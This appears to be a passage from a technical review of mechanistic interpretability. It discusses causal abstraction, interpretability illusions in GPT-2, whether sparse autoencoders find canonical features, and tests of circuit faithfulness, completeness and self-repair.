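But this restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis. If a search with rotations fails, the network may lack the variable or may store it in some other way. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use a vector's direction to record which symbol occurred and its length to record the position. They also say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some variables need several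 dimensions. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence for non-linear encoding in neural networks in general.

The dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title is that researchers may miss variables if they use only linear maps, but can find whatever they look for if they allow any map, and there is no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow. Researchers never settled a similar debate about probes, where the concern was that a complicated probe can learn a property by itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. Even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the network itself on the task, so they may also have learned part of it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features.

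Even where that expectation is right, linear maps can support several algorithms at once. Suppose a layer stores a, b and c in three separate neurons, which the next layer adds up. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 6, 9), a swap along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally raises both by 3.5. This gives (4.5, 5.5, 3) and an output of 13, as the algorithm with S = a + b predicts. A swap along the direction for b + c gives (1, 7, 8) and an output of 16, as the rival algorithm predicts. All three pairings would score 100% on every set of swaps, although the layer hasn't added anything yet. Also testing for a alone could reveal this, because that swap succeeds here but would fail in a layer that contained only the sum of a and b.

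Larger networks have the same problem. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues showing that many algorithms can align with the same neural network.

### A route the model does not normally use

A swap may also succeed by creating an effect that the network doesn't produce on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It can occur in a network with just three hidden neurons, whose values are (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so the network copies its input. Only the third neuron contributes to the output, because the first has no connection to it and the second is always 0.

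With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction halfway between the first two neurons changes the base values to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. The network would still copy every input perfectly if you deleted both neurons, even though the patch seems to show that this direction carries x through the network. The patch works because the first neuron differs between the two inputs, and patching moves part of that difference into the second neuron, which can affect the output but is normally 0.

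Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. Earlier work had shown that the model represents the position of the repeated name. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this information in an MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect through the relevant later weights. If patching along a direction works through the model's usual route, removing that part should make little difference.

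| Patch | Reduction in the model's preference for the correct name | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of 100% would leave the model with no preference between the two names, and a larger one would make it prefer the wrong name. Most of the MLP direction's effect disappears without the ignored part, and patching the whole MLP doesn't reduce the preference at all. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect in the same test. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones.

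They found a stronger version in GPT-2 XL, with pairs of facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A patch along one direction in an MLP could make the model recall the wrong fact, but patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They also proved that each such patch corresponds to a small edit of the weights that has the same effect at that token. Editing a fact can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored it. They expect the illusion to be common, since it can arise wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend searching in the residual stream and confirming the result with other experiments.

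Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded to an earlier version of Makelov et al.'s paper in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop distributed alignment search, is an author of both the reply and the published version of the paper. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and treat the phenomenon as a fact about the geometry of representations. They argue that the representations of different inputs naturally differ along some directions that later weights ignore, so a good unit may include some of those directions.

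Wu and colleagues support this with the three-neuron network. The third neuron's direction is obviously sound, but part of it is irrelevant to the output. If you remove that part and patch along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output changes from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The one direction that everybody accepts would thus fail the check. However, this result depends on the remainder's length. Patching directions normally have length 1, and stretching the remainder to that length gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues expected stretching to make the failure worse, but here it makes the third neuron's direction pass. The suspicious direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The example is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

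Their objections to the experiments are stronger. They consider 4% accuracy, on a task where GPT-2 small scores over 90%, a failure to find the variable rather than a misleading success. They also got 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. The other measure can be misleading because it can show a reduction of about 50% when the probability of the correct name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025, which changes no answers.

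Wu and colleagues object that each direction in the experiment with facts was fitted to a single pair. The two-neuron layer shows how this can mislead. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), a swap along (0.95, −0.32) gives 12, just like a swap along the correct direction. With the source (4, 6, 9), the swap along (0.95, −0.32) gives 16 instead of 13, because it transfers a mixture of S and c. Wu and colleagues want researchers to train on many examples and test on different ones.

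The two groups agree that the residual stream direction is a good unit and that a single successful patch in an MLP isn't enough to establish one. They disagree about whether a unit must use the same route during a patch as during normal operation. The dormant route may be good enough for someone who only wants to change the output, but it is a poor explanation of how the model produces its output without intervention.

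### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network can also contain several circuits that each compute its output. Wu and colleagues mention the computation x − x + x, which copies its input in two different ways. A network could implement it with three neurons that each hold x and have output weights of 1, −1 and 1. There are seven possible circuits, from single neurons to all three together. If you keep one circuit and set the other neurons to zero, the output is x for the first neuron alone, the third alone, and all three together. The other four circuits give −x, 2x or 0.

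So three of the seven circuits reproduce the network perfectly. Two of these tie for smallest, so someone who wants the smallest circuit could choose either. Someone else might want every part that affects the output, and would then have to include all three neurons, because removing any one from the full network changes the result. More accurate measurements wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the two people want different things from a circuit.

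Joshi and colleagues describe this situation using the statistical idea of identifiability. Evidence identifies an explanation only up to an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available tests can't distinguish. New kinds of test can divide the class further. For example, if only one of two iron filings is magnetised, you can't tell them apart by looking at or weighing them, but you can with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a dataset, no method can find separate units for them from that dataset.

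Even if causal abstraction picked out one explanation, that explanation might not be useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit as a causal model that abstracts the circuit and gives nearly the same output. It notes that, under this definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

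### The case for keeping causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the triviality theorem but don't think it refutes causal abstraction. They connect it to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that implementation is trivial if a system implements a program whenever you can map its states onto the program's. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider the new theorem a stronger triviality argument because it applies even to definitions that include this causal requirement.

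They respond by separating implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. You can use even a strange map to control the network through the algorithm's variables. They think it would be hard to ask for more if you only cared about one fixed behaviour of one network at one moment. But researchers usually see a small sample of a model's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs, on a loosely defined task, or after further training. For those purposes, the map has to match the network's workings closely enough to support predictions.

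One of their examples is a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and then computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four objects. The circuit never compares the second pair by itself, but you can define "the second pair matches" as "D₁ equals D₂", which always gives the right value. Under that translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately. But to change only the algorithm's result for the first pair, you would have to fix D₁ and also replace the rule that computes D₂. Most people would deny that the circuit really uses this algorithm, and Geiger, Harding and Icard think this is a judgement about what makes a good explanation.

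They explain the difference with a child who can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm, the child should also manage with up and down arrows, as long as the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness did so only for faces at best. There is some evidence that this works for language models. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies within a range when the currency changes.

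Sutter and colleagues also think generalisation should be important, and one of their experiments supports this. Their flexible maps did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, but the same kind of map worked well on new sentences with familiar names. Testing on unseen data therefore isn't enough by itself. The test data must differ from the training data in a way that matters to the claim, and neither group gives a general rule for choosing it.

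This defence implies that the better explanation may be incomplete, which people who want complete units may not like. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly, and a complete account would have to include the exception. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, since it lets us call the odd case a mistake and may predict more. Their standard also allows the right restrictions on maps to vary between systems and tasks, which brings it close to the pluralism of Williams and colleagues.

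*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) takes the network, the algorithm and a working alignment as given, and examines which further changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve the abstraction. For example, if S occupies a plane, rotating the axes within the plane doesn't affect any swap of the plane as a whole. Such swaps can therefore be evidence for treating the plane as a unit without being evidence for any particular direction inside it.

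### What a passed test supports

If a unit has high interchange accuracy, setting it to values from other inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts, for the kinds of input tested and the kinds of map allowed. This is much more than a probe can show, and it is enough for some work, such as choosing where to steer a model.

The claim that the unit is the model's own variable needs further support. The same search should fail on a network with random weights, and rival algorithms should do worse on swaps where their predictions differ from the proposed algorithm's. The result should also hold for unfamiliar kinds of input and be consistent with the effect of ablating the whole component. Each of these checks can rule out some alternatives, but none guarantees that only one explanation remains.

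Completeness is harder still to establish, because a swap tests the variables in the algorithm and not the parts of the network that the map leaves unassigned. Suppose the adding network has an extra circuit that adds 1 to the output whenever c is 7. If c takes each value from 1 to 10 equally often, swaps of S will agree with the algorithm 90% of the time, and a researcher might well accept that as a good result for a real network. If c is never 7 in the test inputs, the agreement will be 100%. To rule out such a circuit, the researcher would have to either test inputs that would activate it or argue from the weights that it doesn't exist.

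## Whether a network has one correct set of features

Different units can pass the same intervention test. This would matter less if every network had one correct list of features, because researchers could then judge a unit by whether it was on the list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a list canonical. It would be unique (there is no alternative list), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones).

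A canonical list of features could be both causally complete and useful for investigation. If the model computes with these features, describing it in terms of them would leave nothing out. The list would also help investigators, because a latent in one team's SAE would mean the same as its counterpart in another's. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that some researchers hoped to go through all of a model's features and confirm, for example, that it will never lie. That plan only makes sense if the model has a single correct list of features.

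Nobody has a correct list of features to compare an SAE's latents with. But researchers can change things that shouldn't affect which features a model has, such as the SAE's dictionary size or random initialization, and see whether the same latents appear again.

### Larger dictionaries

A single latent in a smaller SAE often becomes several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. In an early case, a latent for base64, a format that writes binary data as ordinary characters, became three latents in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If splitting were the only change with size, larger SAEs would be more detailed versions of smaller ones.

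Leask and colleagues tested this with SAE stitching, which inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction improves, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had, so the researchers use it to replace the latents it overlaps with.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. The GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had no similar latent. The smaller SAE's average reconstruction error was 2.70 when that latent was inactive and 3.29 when it was active, a gap twice as large as in the bigger SAE. The same pattern held on average for 657 latents without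 close counterparts in the smaller SAE. The smaller SAEs were therefore missing information, not just dividing it more coarsely.

Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several smaller-SAE latents, the opposite of splitting. They may combine features, like the "red square" latent that the sparsity penalty favoured in Bushnaq and Chughtai's example.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which reconstructs each decoder direction of another SAE, rather than activations, from a few meta-latents. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, and it used four meta-latents per direction on average. The meta-SAE decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents,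 GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

This is good evidence that many latents have interpretable parts. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so it missed much of what distinguishes one latent from another. The result also doesn't show that the model processes Einstein in parts. In Bushnaq's animal example, the elephant direction is a sum of attribute directions, yet some circuits use it as a whole.

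Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepts that a latent for Einstein may be justified but wants fewer latents that blend concepts elsewhere. Levinson trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalised the SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its directions. On GPT-2 large, a latent for the word "too" split into one for "too hot" and one for "me too". The average gain in an automatic interpretability score was a modest 7.6%, while reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

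### Latents that miss some of their cases

Splitting a feature into several latents does little harm if researchers can find them all. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of tokens starting with L, which split into one latent for lowercase and one for capitals. They also describe a worse problem, feature absorption, in which a latent seems to track a general property but fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead.

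In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent activates on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Another latent activates on "short" in its various forms. When the researchers prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated each latent in turn, the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. They then removed its component along the "starts with S" direction, found with a linear probe, and ablated the rest. This had no significant effect, so the "short" latent had been supplying the first-letter information.

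A little algebra shows why training produces this. Let p be the direction for "starts with S", with strength s, and let c be the direction for "short", with strength t. The same activation can be written in two ways:

s p + t c = (s − t) p + t (c + p)

If the two strengths are equal whenever the word is "short", s − t is zero. The general latent stays off, and a single latent with the direction c + p represents both features. The reconstruction is still perfect, and fewer latents are active. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the SAE's loss when one feature always accompanies another in this way. They found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't get rid of it. The same flaw in a latent labelled "deception" would be serious, because nobody would know which kinds of deception it failed to detect.

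### Different random seeds

Researchers choose an SAE's size on purpose, but the random seed that sets its starting weights is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Two with about 33,000, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%.

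Adding SAEs trained from more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than a full list of the features a model truly uses.

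A latent can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. In many settings, a language model could describe these latents about as accurately as those of the trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network treats each token fairly consistently, so a latent can respond to a single word. The random networks' latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas the trained models' latents became less token-specific in later layers.

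Average scores can also hide problems with the most active latents. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that a dictionary should have one latent for each concept and one concept for each latent, and that latents with a larger share of the total activation should count for more. In the median SAE they examined, the ten latents that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs for over 30%, though every dictionary has thousands of latents. Across hundreds of SAEs, the dominant latents were harder to interpret than the rest and more often duplicated each other.

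### Stable latents and shared subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other SAEs. This shows which latents recur, which a single percentage for the overlap between two SAEs doesn't. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

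Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which mostly responded to rare surface patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. In SAEs trained on GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, although the latents could still get high interpretability scores. Stability is thus a better sign than a high interpretability score that a latent depends on something the model learned. It may also take little compute to estimate, since *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts which latents will recur from six statistics of a single training run. The best predictor of the six is how closely a latent's neighbours crowd around it.

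Even the unstable latents have something in common across runs. Suppose a model uses a plane in activation space. One SAE covers it with three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another covers it with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of two neighbouring directions. Each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latents count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets cover the same plane.

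Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability in GPT-2 arises this way. The unstable latents in one SAE span a subspace that also fits the unstable latents of other SAEs well. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 shared a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise predicts that an SAE's starting weights affect single directions more than the subspaces they span.

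In GPT-2, though, the shared subspace is much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension about 60% of the layer's, compared with 80% for the stable latents. Two SAEs can share a subspace this large and still leave researchers with little idea of what the units inside it are. Gerasimov and colleagues also don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

### The case for atomic features

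Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the variation between SAEs. They ask what SAEs would look like if atomic features did exist but each SAE had room for only some of them. Their theory starts from one postulate, a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis:

f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the model's representation of an input x. The matrix A contains one direction for each of M features, and z(x) gives the features' strengths, which are never negative. At most K features are active on any input.

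The postulate also requires that the active features can be recovered from the representation. It ensures this by ruling out any combination of up to 2K directions that comes close to cancelling out, where K is the maximum number of features active at once. If two different sets of K features could produce the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give such a cancellation. For example, three directions at 120 degrees to each other meet this condition if only one feature can be active at a time. They fail it if two can be active, because the condition then covers all three directions, which add up to zero.

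With help from AI, Peng and colleagues proved that such a dictionary has no efficient rival, and they verified their theoretical results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Suppose another dictionary also meets the condition on cancellation and reproduces every representation exactly. It must be the same dictionary in a different order if any one of these is true:

- it has the same number of units, M, and the same maximum number active at once, K
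- it always needs fewer than K active units
- it has fewer than M units and always needs fewer than 2K active ones

So a smaller dictionary can be exact only if, on some inputs, it uses at least twice as many units.

This theorem requires every set of K features to occur together somewhere in the inputs, with strengths that vary freely. For example, a single "blue square" direction can represent every blue square exactly if blue and square always have strength 1, but not if their strengths vary independently, because one direction fixes the ratio between them. The condition is hard to meet because it also requires some object to be red and blue at once, and many real features exclude each other.

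The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the atoms are the only units a model uses. Suppose that in Bushnaq's example each input mentions one animal. The thousand animal directions then count as the atoms, because they need only one active unit per input. The fifty attribute directions reproduce the same activations but need many active units at a time, so they don't meet the theorem's definition of an efficient rival. Some circuits still use attribute directions, such as those for size and furriness, even though they aren't atoms.

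Real SAEs are too small to hold every feature and never reproduce activations exactly. For them, Peng and colleagues proved a second result, which they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every feature beyond the m most common ones. An SAE with m latents will approximately recover feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

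where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the SAE. As m grows, T(m) falls, so larger SAEs recover more features, starting with the most common. The SAE's error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it must allow the right number of active latents, and each feature must sometimes occur without any given other one.

The guarantee is fairly weak. If the share of the rth most common feature is proportional to 1/r², the number of features that an SAE is guaranteed to recover grows with the square root of its size. Making the SAE 32 times larger would then multiply this number by less than six. In the researchers' simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

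A further version covers features that always accompany a more general one, as "short" accompanies "starts with S". It predicts that a large enough SAE will have latents for both, which seems to contradict the work on absorption. The results differ because they assume different feature strengths. As in the algebra above, the activation can be written as (s − t) p + t (c + p), but an SAE can use this form only if s − t is never negative, because its strengths can't be negative. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the two features have equal strengths, so absorption is possible. Peng and colleagues assume that the specific feature is sometimes stronger, which rules out this form. Only measurements inside language models can show which assumption is more realistic.

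### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on the embedding models gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a text into a single vector for search or comparison. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. At most 15% of these directions matched between collections, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the collections probably doesn't explain most of the overlap.

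They also found general latents that disappeared and later came back. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, one latent detected at least 88% of the examples for each of four prefixes, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the SAE with 2,048, the latent closest to a general "a" detected only 24% of the "ab" examples and 39% of the "as" examples, because more specific latents detected the rest instead. In the SAE with 131,072, a general "a" latent detected at least 93% of each group, alongside separate latents for the four prefixes. On this account, splitting happens when an SAE has room for some specific latents but not yet for the general one. This drop in detection disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones, so too much sparsity may be the main cause.

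These tests measure whether latents recur, not whether a model computes with them. An embedding is also the model's final output, so no later layer uses it. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the predictions on residual streams next, which would bear more directly on what a language model uses.

### Structure that single directions miss

Some features may need more than one direction. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 SAE latents produced a circle of activations for the names of weekdays. The circle is two-dimensional, and the angle indicates the day. An SAE can cover it with seven latents, one for each day. But if a later layer added three days by rotating the circle, those latents would make one simple operation look like seven separate facts, such as that Monday leads to Thursday. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*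 (2026) argues that standard training encourages this splitting, because its objective favours using more directions than are needed to span the subspace.

Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can produce curved shapes if their strengths are correlated, even when their directions are unrelated. In their SAEs, small sets of latents recovered such shapes for dates and colours. A circle therefore doesn't refute the atomic theory, but it also doesn't show whether the model uses seven separate day features or one angle. An intervention could help decide, for instance by setting the angle halfway between Monday and Tuesday and checking what later layers do.

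Adding up the directions of words has another limitation, which is that it ignores their order. If a sentence's representation were just the sum of its words' directions, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be identical. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks combine each item, or filler, with a role such as subject or object. They combine the two vectors by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives a table. If cats is (1, 0), dogs is (0, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1), the two sentences give different tables (leaving out the verb):

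| Sentence | Row for cats | Row for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The full scheme adds up the tables for all the pairs and linearly transforms the sum into a vector. McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to networks' internal representations, then replaced those representations with the formula's output and ran the rest of each network. Small recurrent networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list. The approximation was poor when every letter had the same role.

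Researchers found similar structure in seven large language models and could also edit it. After they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The product of a role (such as the subject's adjective) and a filler (such as "clever") can therefore be a unit with predictable causal effects.

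Each word-role pair, such as "cats as subject", could still be given its own direction, and a sum of such directions would fit the atomic theory's equation. But 10,000 words in 20 roles would need 200,000 directions, whereas the product scheme builds them all from 10,020 vectors. The formula also worked for new combinations, such as "scientist" as a subject when the fitting data contained the word only in other roles, which would be surprising if each pair had an unrelated direction. A dictionary could list every pair correctly without including the rule by which the model forms them.

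A good fit doesn't show exactly which roles a network uses, because the researchers had to propose the roles themselves and a detailed set of roles can reproduce a simpler one. The researchers also make no claim about how the network computes these representations.

Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions whether a list of features could be complete. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith accepts the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis but argues that many successful examples do little to establish the strong version. It is also unclear which concepts should count as simple. A dog could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and adding latents can always divide concepts further, until every example in the data has its own latent.

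Smith also argues that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. AlphaZero, a chess program, might prefer one move to another because a long search through possible continuations found that it led to better results on average. The choice must be stored somewhere, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole, so no list of features would contain them. Smith would be fairly surprised to find an explicit search of this kind in a language model, but collections of circuits and rules of thumb could hold knowledge in a similar way. A model could also have variables like a loop counter in a program, which matter to the computation but correspond to nothing in the text. Researchers who interpret latents by looking at the texts that activate them would probably misunderstand such a variable. SAEs can still find many real features, and Smith works on SAEs too.

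### How far the findings conflict

The papers disagree partly because they count different things. The 70% that Peng and colleagues report amounts to about 3,000 latents in a small SAE, which would be only 2% of the latents in their largest one. The 30% that Paulo and Belrose report is a share of all the latents, including very rare ones, in an SAE about the size of that largest one. A larger SAE can contain more recurring latents even if a smaller proportion of its latents recur. Paulo and Belrose's figures work out at about 39,000 shared latents for Llama and 14,000 for Pythia, although the comparison is rough because the models differ. Peng and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues agree that latents that are active more often are more likely to recur.

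When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80, the stable share fell from 62% to 50%, and Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap when more were active. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that splitting happens because SAEs have too few active latents, since allowing more should then bring different SAEs closer to the same atoms. Perhaps 32 was already more than GPT-2 needed at that layer, or perhaps the extra latents captured features too rare for an SAE of that size to recover. Neither study tests these explanations.

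Researchers also disagree about which latents are the basic ones. Leask and colleagues break the latents of a large SAE into parts that resemble the latents of a small one. Peng and colleagues instead describe the latents of small SAEs as mixtures of those in their largest SAE, which they treat as stand-ins for the atoms. Both decompositions give readable results, so we can't use readability to decide which set is more fundamental.

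The atomic theory also predicts that mixtures sharing an atom should point in similar directions, and that this similarity should fade once an SAE is large enough to separate them. The median cosine similarity between latents for prefixes starting with "a" fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one with 131,072. The SAE that Leask and colleagues decomposed had 49,152 latents, so it may have been too small to separate the mixtures, or GPT-2's residual stream may be organised differently from an embedding.

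Even a latent that always recurs may not be one of the model's variables. Bushnaq and Chughtai warned that a regular pattern in the training data could appear in every SAE without any later layer using it. About 11,000 latents in the two embedding models' largest SAEs, or 8% of each dictionary, had closely matching activations, which suggests that some features reflect regularities in language as well as the workings of one network. Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to testing causal importance. They found that removing stable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. But they removed latents in large groups, so their results show that the groups matter, not what any one latent does. For now, researchers have better reason to expect a common feature to recur in another SAE than to expect any SAE to contain all the features a model uses.

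## How much of a model's behaviour current features and circuits account for

Researchers can't count how many features an explanation leaves out without a full list of the model's features. They can still test whether the omissions matter by disabling everything outside the explanation and checking whether the model behaves as before.

### Three tests for a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out three such tests in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. For example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found a circuit for this task made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

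They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the model M, F(C) for that of the circuit C with all other heads disabled, and C∖K for the circuit without a set of heads K. The tests are:

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(C) − F(M)| is small.
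- Completeness: removing any set K of the circuit's heads hurts both equally, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K.
- Minimality: every head matters to the circuit, at least once some other set K is gone.

A circuit can be faithful to a model but incomplete. Suppose heads A and B both detect repeated names, and the model acts as an OR gate, outputting 1 if either head detects one. On a sentence with a repeated name, a circuit that contains only A also outputs 1, so it is perfectly faithful. But if you remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit outputs 0 while the model still outputs 1 because of B, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

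A circuit with both heads passes the completeness test. The minimality test removes B first, and removing A then takes the output from 1 to 0. This shows that A is not superfluous, even though removing it alone changes nothing.

In GPT-2 small, the full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, which is 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1%. The circuit did worse on completeness, which Wang and colleagues tested by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model and measuring the gap in logit difference between them. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a search that added heads one at a time to widen the gap found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large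 as the full model's original logit difference.

A smaller circuit that left out several groups of heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the larger circuit did. Removing whole classes of heads easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, so a researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have chosen the worse explanation.

Even the larger circuit covers only part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running, and the model could no longer do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first. The circuit also describes only one kind of sentence. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. They got the idea for this test from the circuit, but some heads then attended to the second "Mary", a behaviour their analysis didn't cover.

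### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found something resembling the OR gate when they disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which don't normally copy the name to the output, had started copying it. Wang and colleagues called these Backup Name Mover Heads and added eight of them to the circuit. Four closely resembled the regular heads, but another seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

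Wang and colleagues suspected that this self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but didn't test the idea.

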